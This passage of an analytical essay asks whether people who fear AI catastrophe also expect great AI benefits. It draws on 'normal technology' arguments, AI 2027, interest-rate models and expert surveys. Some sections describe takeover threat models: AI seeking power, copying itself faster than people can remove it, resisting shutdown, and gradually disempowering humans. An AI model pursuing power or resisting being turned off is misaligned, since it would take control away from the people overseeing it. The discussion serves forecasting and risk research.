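An AI could also seek power without an urge to dominate if, as Carlsmith claims, power helps with a wide variety of goals. And preventable accidents can still happen. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to doubt that they will build the guardrails he is counting on.

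### Narayanan and Kapoor: a normal technology

The best-known case against both forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They reject that assumption but don't call AI trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

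Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will have transformative effects but expect them to come slowly, so "neither" describes them only if transformation has to be sudden or involve superintelligence. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people reorganise their work around it. A capable model may still be too unreliable to sell. If an AI travel agent books the right flight nine times out of ten, most customers would rather book their own.

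"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as a precedent for the slow adoption of AI. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption also protects people, because nobody will hand an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones.

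*AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of the replies, objects that comparisons with electricity miss the main question of whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may be true, but the objection includes no mechanism that would make AI spread faster.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027 and quickly reaching superintelligence. In one ending AI kills humanity, and in the other people keep control and become very rich, so the scenario ties both catastrophe and transformation to the same advance in capability. It largely avoids the problem of slow adoption, because an AI company can use its own product the day it works, even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI. A dangerous system could therefore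 exist before most of the economy had changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare their view with the *AI 2027* scenario and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground. One difficulty is that AI self-improvement either takes off, in which case a forecast of gradual change soon fails, or it doesn't, and the events of *AI 2027* never begin. The two sides still agreed on a good deal in a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in late 2025. They accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can match people in all areas, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal.

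In July 2026, Narayanan himself wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He says people should take that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes his forecast easier to test. It is also a concession, because anyone who thinks self-improvement has begun can now accept his whole account of ordinary technologies and still expect something extraordinary.

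The evidence on that condition is mixed. In an August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay draws on two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in which agents did all the engineering needed to answer unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. There were only two cases, though, and the engineering was a large part of the work.

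Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes a much bolder view, according to Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). He thinks AI now has the intelligence to surpass people in every field. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim on 21 November 2026 to have proved, with Claude's help, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj wrote. Wang says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor could agree and reply that closing such gaps takes decades.

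The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence more directly. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines. In his view, every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that its successors will at some point exceed people. His reply counts against the claim that intelligences can't be compared, but it doesn't address the need for experiments, which even Amodei concedes.

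### Catastrophe without general intelligence

A person who thinks AGI is unlikely could still fear extinction if less capable AI could cause it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that AI could conceivably threaten humanity's existence without human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. They wrote to guide researchers who were already concerned, and they say they are not trying to show that such a catastrophe is likely.

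Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if releasing it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop. A system might do this with one or two extreme abilities, such as copying itself faster than people can remove the copies, even if it were very bad at law or poetry. Its developers might not recognise how powerful it was. Critch and Krueger argue that because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and a food supply, an unstoppable process that changes the planet without regard for those needs would probably kill everyone.

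Critch and Krueger's argument separates extinction from AGI more clearly than it separates extinction from powerful AI. A system that changed the planet as much as humanity has would easily count as transformative, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. The argument does weaken the forecast of benefits, because a machine that can only copy itself wouldn't cure diseases. Critch and Krueger still expect a lot from AI, and they begin by saying that it could alleviate poverty and automate medical research.

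*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, which requires much less capable AI. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken a society over years. Fake videos destroy trust in the news, automated attacks damage computer networks, surveillance strengthens governments that abuse it, and economic shocks leave people poorer and angrier. Each harm makes the others harder to repair. Then a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

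Existing AI could cause versions of these harms, so someone could accept this argument and still expect AI to remain a fairly ordinary technology. It is harder to explain why the collapse would be permanent and worldwide, since societies have recovered from wars, plagues and long periods of misrule, and some countries would probably cope better than others. A critic could therefore accept that the collapse would happen and still doubt that it would meet the definition of catastrophe. It is also harder to blame AI if the same society might have collapsed for other reasons.

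To contribute to a biological attack, AI only needs to know enough biology to help malicious people do what they couldn't have done alone. That is a much lower bar than AGI, and it doesn't require the AI to have long-term plans or goals of its own. But killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, since a disease would have to reach isolated communities and overcome every attempt at quarantine and treatment. The more a person expects AI to help design such a disease, the more they should expect it to help design medicines, although the medicines might arrive too late.

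The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and their co-authors, is a borderline case. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who might refuse to fire has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and fights the wars, that reason weakens. Companies and governments that keep slower humans in charge lose to competitors that don't, and people gradually lose the means to object.

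This could happen without any AI rebelling, even if each system does what its owner asks. But it requires AI to outperform people at almost every kind of work, so the argument depends on the capability premise as much as Amodei's optimism does. It challenges only the idea that catastrophe requires a takeover. Critics can reply that people will still have votes and property during the change, and that obedient AI could help them see the problem and organise. That would work only if enough people acted before their votes and property stopped mattering.

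| Route to catastrophe | What the AI has to be able to do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepotent technology | Change the planet as much as humanity has, unstoppably | Release it, perhaps without knowing its power |
| Accumulative risk | Deceive, spy and disrupt, as existing AI partly can | Fail to repair the damage |
| Engineered pandemic | Give expert help with biology | Choose the aim and carry out the attack |
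| Gradual disempowerment | Outperform people at nearly all work | Compete by handing over more control |

Accumulative risk and the engineered pandemic are the only scenarios that clearly let someone expect a catastrophe from AI that never becomes transformative, and in both it is hard to explain why the damage would be permanent.

### A distant danger

Some people appear to fear AI without believing in its power because they expect the power to arrive late. Someone might give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2150, and think it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. Their p(doom) would be 5% by 2050 and 40% by 2150. They would look like a sceptic in a survey about the next 25 years and like a doomer in one about the next 125.

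There is a good argument for worrying early. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists compared advanced AI to a message from an alien civilisation saying that it would arrive in a few decades. Sensible people would make plans before the aliens landed. Critch and Krueger also treat the arrival date of advanced AI as unknown and consider this a reason to start research immediately.

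A century of preparation ought to reduce the conditional risk, so someone who keeps it at 50% has to explain why the time won't help. They might think that researchers can't test methods of control until the dangerous systems exist, or that companies will race each other whenever the technology arrives. Both views are coherent, but someone who holds either one still accepts the capability premise that AI will be enormously powerful, and disagrees with Amodei about when.

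### Are the optimists really sceptics?

Most of the people in this section have unusually detailed opinions, so they may not represent others who dismiss the danger. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) objects to describing the debate as "doomers" against "optimists". He writes that few people who worry about AI think humanity is doomed, just as people who want to regulate power stations aren't "electricity doomers". In his experience, the vast majority of their opponents don't believe in superintelligence, so they aren't optimists about it.

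He calls these people normalizers. Some expect the AI bubble to burst. Others are excited about start-ups or worried about biased algorithms, but they have the same arguments about AI that they had about cryptocurrency and social media. An optimistic investor and a pessimistic critic of Silicon Valley may both see AI as just another tech product.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar claim in *The Three AI Pills*. He writes that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do, and that most economists and people in government underestimate even existing systems. Mowshowitz expects AI to surpass people at almost everything within our lifetimes, so he may be quick to attribute other people's calm to ignorance. Severin Field's survey of AI experts suggests that they also divide over whether AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

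For Yglesias to be right, most people with a low p(doom) must also have a low C. Suppose 100 people each put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% or less. If 70 of them give superintelligence a 5% chance and 30 give it an 80% chance, he is right, and most opponents of the doomers expect neither the catastrophe nor the country of geniuses. If instead 70 give it an 80% chance and 30 give it a 5% chance, the typical opponent is someone like Andreessen, who expects AI to be powerful but dismisses the danger.

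Yglesias was describing participants in a public argument in 2024, and a sample of AI company employees or voters could give a different answer. Some of the sceptics he described may also have changed their minds as AI improved, so his description could have been accurate then but be out of date now.

Even if most people who reject the argument for AI catastrophe are sceptical that superintelligence is coming, not all of them would become frightened if they were convinced that it was. Some might agree with Belrose and Pope that it would be easy to control. To find out how many would become frightened, a researcher would have to ask each person how likely superintelligence is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it arrived.

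## How a shared premise makes forecasts rise and fall together

People's capability credences, C, and conditional risks, q, determine whether those who fear catastrophe also tend to expect great benefits. The result depends on whether people disagree more about capability or about conditional risk.

### Disagreement about capability and about risk

Let D be the probability that a person gives to catastrophe, and let U be the probability they give to a good transformation:

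D = C × q

U = C × (1 − q)

In these formulas, every outcome short of catastrophe counts as good once powerful AI exists. This keeps the arithmetic simple but is crude, because people could keep control of their future and still gain little from AI.

Suppose two people both put q at 10%. One puts C at 20%, and so gives catastrophe a 2% chance and a good transformation 18%. The other puts C at 80% and gives 8% and 72%, so both forecasts are higher. Now suppose two people both put C at 20%, but one puts q at 10% and the other puts it at 30%. The first gives catastrophe 2% and a good transformation 18%, while the second gives 6% and 14%. The second person's forecast is four points higher for catastrophe and four points lower for a good transformation.

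A real population contains both kinds of disagreement. The covariance of D and U shows which kind wins. It is positive if people with a high D tend to have a high U, and negative if they tend to have a low one. Suppose that C and q are independent, meaning that a person's C tells you nothing about their q. Write E for an average over everyone and m for the average q. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

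Cov(D, U) = E[C²q(1 − q)] − E[Cq] × E[C(1 − q)]

Because C and q are independent, each average splits into a part about C and a part about q:

Cov(D, U) = E[C²] × E[q(1 − q)] − E[C]² × m(1 − m)

The variance of q, written Var(q), measures how widely people's values of q spread around m. The average of q² is m² + Var(q), so E[q(1 − q)] equals m(1 − m) − Var(q). Likewise, E[C²] − E[C]² is the variance of C. Substituting gives

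Cov(D, U) = Var(C) × m(1 − m) − E[C²] × Var(q).

Disagreement about capability pushes the covariance up, and disagreement about conditional risk pushes it down. The two beliefs go together if

Var(C) / E[C²] > Var(q) / [m(1 − m)].

The right-hand side is 0 if everybody gives the same conditional risk. It is 1 if each person is certain either that powerful AI would be fatal or that it would be safe, and then the condition can't hold.

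The table shows two invented populations, each with four equally common types of people. C is 20% or 80% in both populations, while q is 10% or 30% in the first and 0% or 80% in the second.

| Population | C | q | Catastrophe (D) | Good transformation (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement about risk | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |
| | 80% | 10% | 8% | 72% |
| | 80% | 30% | 24% | 56% |
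| Sharp disagreement about risk | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% |

Var(C) is 0.09 and E[C²] is 0.34 in both populations. In the population with mild disagreement about risk, m is 0.2 and Var(q) is 0.01, so the covariance is 0.0144 − 0.0034 = 0.011. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations of D and U gives a correlation of about +0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the population with sharp disagreement about risk, m is 0.4 and Var(q) is 0.16, so the covariance is 0.0216 − 0.0544 = −0.0328 and the correlation is about −0.42.

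Even in the second population, people who fear catastrophe tend to think AI will be powerful. The covariance of D with C is m × Var(C), which can't be negative, and their correlation is about +0.46, compared with +0.72 in the first population. In a survey of the second population, people who fear catastrophe would therefore be more likely than others to say that AI will transform the world, but less likely to say that it will transform the world for the better.

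The correlation between D and U also depends on who is sampled. Suppose everyone at an AI company puts C at 90%. The employees then disagree only about q, so the correlation among them is −1. The wider public might include many of the people Yglesias calls normalizers, who expect neither outcome, and including them would raise the correlation. A critic who knows only AI researchers and a pollster who interviews voters could therefore accurately report opposite patterns.

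Independence is a strong assumption, and without it a shared premise doesn't guarantee even that people who believe more in AI's power also fear catastrophe more. A population might consist of engineers who put C at 80% and q at 10%, and philosophers who doubt that anyone will build such a machine but are almost sure it would be lethal, so they put C at 20% and q at 90%. The philosophers would then give catastrophe an 18% chance and the engineers only 8%, although the engineers are more confident that the machine will be built.

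### Why short timelines might go with a high p(doom)

If people who expect AGI soon also report a higher p(doom), there are at least four possible reasons. The simplest is that the question has a deadline. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and Ben gives it a 30% chance, but both put q, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, at 20%. Asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, Ana says 18% and Ben says 6%. This assumes that any catastrophe would follow AGI quickly enough to meet the deadline. Ana's answer is three times Ben's, although they agree about how dangerous AGI would be.

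A short timeline could also raise q itself, because it leaves less time to prepare. Ana might put the conditional risk at 30% for AGI in 2029 and 10% for AGI in 2070. The effect could be smaller, or it could reverse if delay mostly gave careless developers time to catch up.

Or the two beliefs might have a common cause. Someone who thinks AI will improve itself very rapidly has reason to expect AGI soon, because AI will do much of the remaining research, and reason to think people will get little chance to correct mistakes. Because this person doesn't infer the danger from the date, they might still put q at 30% if they learned that AGI would not arrive until 2070. They would expect the final steps to be just as fast then.

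The last possibility is that people get both views from a group they belong to, like the families with the engineer's newsletter in the dam example. A student might join an AI safety reading group, make friends there and pick up its timelines along with its fears. The group may well be right about both.

Different questions can separate these explanations. If forecasters are told to assume that HLMI exists, C is 100% for everybody, so their answer is q. If the deadline was the whole explanation, Ana and Ben will now both answer 20% and the link will disappear. This works only if the catastrophe has no deadline either. If forecasters are told to assume that HLMI exists "at some point" and then estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, Ben will still give a lower number than Ana, because he expects HLMI to arrive too late to cause extinction by then.

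Assuming that HLMI exists doesn't fix its date, though. Ana may picture it in 2035 and Ben in 2120, after another 85 years of safety research. A researcher could therefore ask both of them to assume that HLMI arrives in 2035, and then that it arrives in 2085. If time to prepare explains the rest of the link, both should give a lower risk for 2085, and their estimates for each date should match. If Ana still gives the higher number for both dates, something else explains that difference.

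It is harder to distinguish a common cause from a group's influence. The researcher could ask people how quickly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it, then compare those who give the same answer. If short timelines no longer go with a high q among those people, belief in rapid self-improvement is a plausible common cause. But people could also have learned that belief from their group, so the comparison doesn't rule out the group's influence.

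Experiments would be better. A researcher could ask randomly chosen participants to read an argument for rapid self-improvement that mentions neither dates nor danger. If their timelines shorten and their q rises, belief in rapid self-improvement can cause both changes. To test the influence of groups, the researcher could find a reading group that admits people by lottery and, a year later, compare the applicants it admitted with those it turned away. This would show whether joining changes people's views, but not whether friendship or good arguments caused the change.

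### Interest rates that rise for good and bad news

Economists have proposed using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to measure belief in transformative AI without surveys. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these rates should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save because an extra dollar will mean little to them later, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

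The Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, expresses this as

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. Under log utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and σ equals 1. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, because people also discount a future in which they may not exist.

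Suppose people discount next year by 1% out of impatience. With 10% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 1 + 10 = 11%. With 2% growth and an 8% yearly risk of extinction, it is 1 + 2 + 8, also 11%. (Compounding the percentages instead of adding them brings the second rate closer to 12%, but a slightly smaller risk would make the two match again.) Someone who saw only the interest rate could not tell whether investors expected fast growth or a high risk of extinction.

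In a forum post of January 2023 that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish modeled a more realistic case. They took their timeline from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates gave transformative AI about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed that, if it arrived, it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. In their model the 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. When they raised the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrived from 0% to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

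The conditional risk matters so little because 30% growth is so fast. After 20 years of it, people would consume about 190 times as much as before. With log utility, an extra dollar would then be worth 1/190 as much to them, so people would have almost as little reason to save as if they expected nobody to be alive to spend the money. Timelines made a much bigger difference. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added half a percentage point to the rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 added 6.5 points.

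The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably not coming soon or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who bet on rising rates could make a lot of money. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also treats high rates as a sign of AGI, whether good or bad.

Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters raised their expectations of long-term growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But growth expectations accounted for at most about a tenth of the changes in rates. The evidence on extinction risk is more indirect. Nobody can measure how that risk has changed, so the evidence comes from individuals who learn that they will live longer or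 die sooner. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

Share prices may not show whether investors expect AI to cause a boom or extinction. Nvidia's shareholders would gain nothing from extinction, but even a boom could lower share prices, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Governments might also seize the profits, or a privately held company might earn them.

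### Reasons to distrust the rate

Some critics doubt that traders have thought about transformative AI. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' post guessed that traders had no estimate of its probability, in which case prices can't reflect one. Others replied that traders who ignored such an important probability would be passing up profits. But those profits are hard to collect, which weakens the reply. A bet on 30-year rates may take many years to pay off, and it never pays if AI kills everyone before the market notices the danger.

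Uncertainty can also keep interest rates low. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to multiply their income by ten or to halve it, perhaps by taking their job. On average, they expect to be more than five times richer. With log utility, an extra dollar would be worth a tenth of its present value to them if they became rich and twice its present value if they became poor. The average is 1.05 times its present value, so they have slightly more reason to save than someone who expects no change. Chow and colleagues allow for uncertainty but doubt that it cancels the rise in rates. In their post's model, adding a 20% chance of economic stagnation by 2053 cut the rise from about three percentage points to about two.

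Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also gives people new and better things to buy. Televisions, for example, have become better as well as cheaper. If AI makes a dollar more useful in the future than it is now, people should save more, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues' paper concedes that new goods could stop a boom from raising rates, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them. In that case, a high rate would be a sign only that people fear extinction, and no longer that they might be hoping for a boom.

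The gains from AI may also go mostly to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Investors in risky assets collect most of the gains, while the households that set the price of safe bonds may see their incomes fall, and they save because they expect this. Chow and colleagues had argued in their post that a newly rich minority would dominate the market through its wealth, but that argument is weaker if the minority mostly holds shares.

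### How bonds react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond investors respond to AI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so MIT Sloan's summary of the study is wrong to describe bond prices as falling.

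To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates would produce a result that extreme about 4% of the time (p = 0.039, corrected for the number of bonds examined). With 30 days on each side, the p-value was 0.132, which is not statistically significant.

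They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that shortened timelines, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. Yields still fell around these releases when the economists dropped any three dates, although dropping some combinations made the falls statistically insignificant. The falls also appeared in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is encouraging because Andrews and Farboodi first reported the pattern using only releases from 2023 and 2024.

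So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple Ramsey argument implies. Taken literally, the fall means that each release lowered the yearly growth investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they give to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, or some of each. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an abundance so complete that nobody needs money. The model can't separate the two, because a bond is useless to its owner in both cases. If the whole effect were on growth, 30 releases would have lowered expected yearly growth by about 1.5 points in total, which would be an odd response to better AI models. Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

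A change in the perceived chance of extinction or total abundance can't fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. Either outcome would make both an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day useless, so a change in its chance should move both prices by the same percentage. But the ratio of the prices changed, so beliefs about less extreme futures, perhaps including inflation, must have changed too.

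Maresca's model gives one reason good news about AI could lower yields. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron call the falling yields a puzzle in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, and suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring that debt against default should have moved as well, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost.

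In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall when a company releases a model but keeps its weights (the numbers needed to run it) private, and rise when a developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run the model. Investors may therefore be reacting partly to who will profit from AI, not just to how powerful it will become.

If any of these explanations is right, low rates don't show that investors doubt transformative AI, and the rates of 2022 were weaker evidence for long timelines than they first appeared. Even a better model of interest rates couldn't show whether the same people hold both beliefs. A market in which half the investors expect extinction and half expect abundance could produce the same rate as one in which every investor thinks both are possible.

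## What surveys show about timelines and catastrophe

A survey, unlike a bond price, can record when each person expects AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The most direct result comes from a survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers ran the survey in February 2026, and 59 respondents let them publish their answers.

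The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The correlation between a person's AGI year and their estimate of the risk was r = −0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to think a catastrophe more likely.

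### A weak link among worried people

Squaring −0.25 gives about 0.06, so AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variation in people's risk estimates. The link could also be a fluke. The usual way to check is to convert r to a quantity called z, which behaves more like an ordinary average:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

For 59 people, z is −0.255, with a standard error of 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero. The interval also assumes a random sample, which the summit's guests were not.

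The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The middle half of the AGI dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. With those spreads, the result means that attendees who expected AGI a year earlier gave risk estimates roughly 1.5 points higher on average. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 would on average give a risk seven or eight points higher than someone who expected it in 2035. Individual risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%, so knowing an attendee's timeline would barely help you guess their p(doom).

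The true link might be stronger, because the questions could be interpreted in many ways. The risk question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another wouldn't count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. The definition of AGI included manual jobs, and one respondent said that their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had been about computer work alone. Someone who expects robots to arrive slowly may still think AI is just as dangerous.

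Differences like these add noise, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If half the variance in each answer was noise, a true correlation of −0.5 would have come out as −0.25. Nobody knows how much noise there was, so the exact number is unreliable, but there is no basis for doubling it.

A deadline can create a link between AGI dates and risk, but the 2100 deadline probably explains little of the link here. Every respondent's AGI date fell between 2027 and 2045, at least 55 years before the deadline. Suppose Ana's date is 2030 and she gives AGI a 98% chance of arriving by 2100, while Ben's date is 2045 and he gives it 90%. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AGI arrives by 2100, their overall estimates will be 29% and 27%. The deadline creates a gap of about two points, while the rough slope above implies more than 20 points for dates 15 years apart.

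The gap could be somewhat larger, because we can infer little about the late end of a person's forecast from their 50% date. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who is well known for expecting superintelligence soon, gave it about a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Still, the deadline could explain most of the link only if respondents differed much more about the chance of AGI by 2100 than their dates suggest.

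Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards wanting the field to spend more of its resources on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This is a small clue that people with short timelines weren't just gloomier in general, but it fits each of the remaining explanations in the previous section, so they all remain possible.

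A critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared similar views and then sent them memos by prominent people who held those views. One of the people who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. If the memos had moved everybody by the same amount, they would have changed the averages without creating a correlation between short timelines and fear of catastrophe. To create that correlation, they would have had to shorten the timelines of the same people whose fears they raised.

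### What the choice of guests could hide

Selecting people for their concern can also weaken the link between expecting AGI early and expecting catastrophe. For example, four people might expect AGI early and put the risk at 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, while four others expect it late and put the risk at 1%, 5%, 15% and 35%. The early group averages 20% and the late group 14%. If only those who put the risk above 10% choose careers in the field and get invited to a summit, three people from the early group and two from the late group attend, and both groups average 25%. The link disappears among attendees because people who expect AGI late need some other reason to be worried enough to attend.

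The narrow range of dates has a similar effect. If nearly everyone expects AGI within the same decade or so, timelines can't explain much of the disagreement about risk, however strongly they influence it. Inviting people who think AGI is a century away would test that influence much better.

The summit's organisers asked how dangerous AI would be and when it would become powerful, but not how likely it was to cure diseases or enrich the world. Their result is therefore evidence that people who expect powerful AI soon tend to be more afraid of it. It doesn't directly show whether people who fear AI are also hopeful about its benefits.

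### Field's tools and agents

Surveys that include people outside the AI safety field can show whether worried and unworried people disagree about how capable AI will become, whether it can be controlled, or both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, where Field was also a fellow.

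Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for the six statements most relevant to capability and control.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
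| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers differ from the academics on both capability and control. They are 1.17 points more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and 1.64 points less inclined to think that people can always turn a bad AI off. We would expect this if a high C and a high q both lead people into safety research. The academics lean slightly towards thinking that advanced AI will want to preserve itself, so the groups disagree more about whether AI could successfully resist people than about whether it would try.

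The safety researchers' nine averages are all exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7), so the group probably had only seven people. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by 0.57, about half the gap on existing methods. A group that small, whose members mostly came through the same fellowship, can't represent safety researchers in general.

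The statement about existing methods is also an imperfect measure of C. LeCun, for example, would reject it, but he is trying to build human-level AI by another route. An academic who gave the statement a 2 might agree with him or might think AGI will never exist.

Field looked for beliefs that tend to occur together and found two clusters. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people agree with some beliefs from each cluster. For instance, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such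 risks were overstated.

Field drew the clusters from the five statements with the strongest correlations, all of which concern danger or control. The statement that existing methods can produce AGI isn't among them. Field reports that agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was also highly correlated with other beliefs, but that statement combines a claim about timing with a judgement about priorities. On this evidence, the clusters reflect disagreement about q more clearly than disagreement about C.

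Field reports that people in the tool cluster prefer "shorter timelines", meaning that they want AGI sooner, not that they expect it sooner. The participants chose between never building AGI, building it eventually, building it soon and building it as fast as possible. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who think a technology is easy to control can be expected to want it sooner. This doesn't contradict the summit's result, because someone can want AGI never to exist and still expect it in 2030.

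Field also suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with many different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, and 63% of those surveyed had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which could also explain the gap. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, about as weak as the summit's. Of the 111 participants, 24 dropped out before the final third of the survey, which followed a short reading exercise.

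### Hope and fear in the AI Impacts surveys

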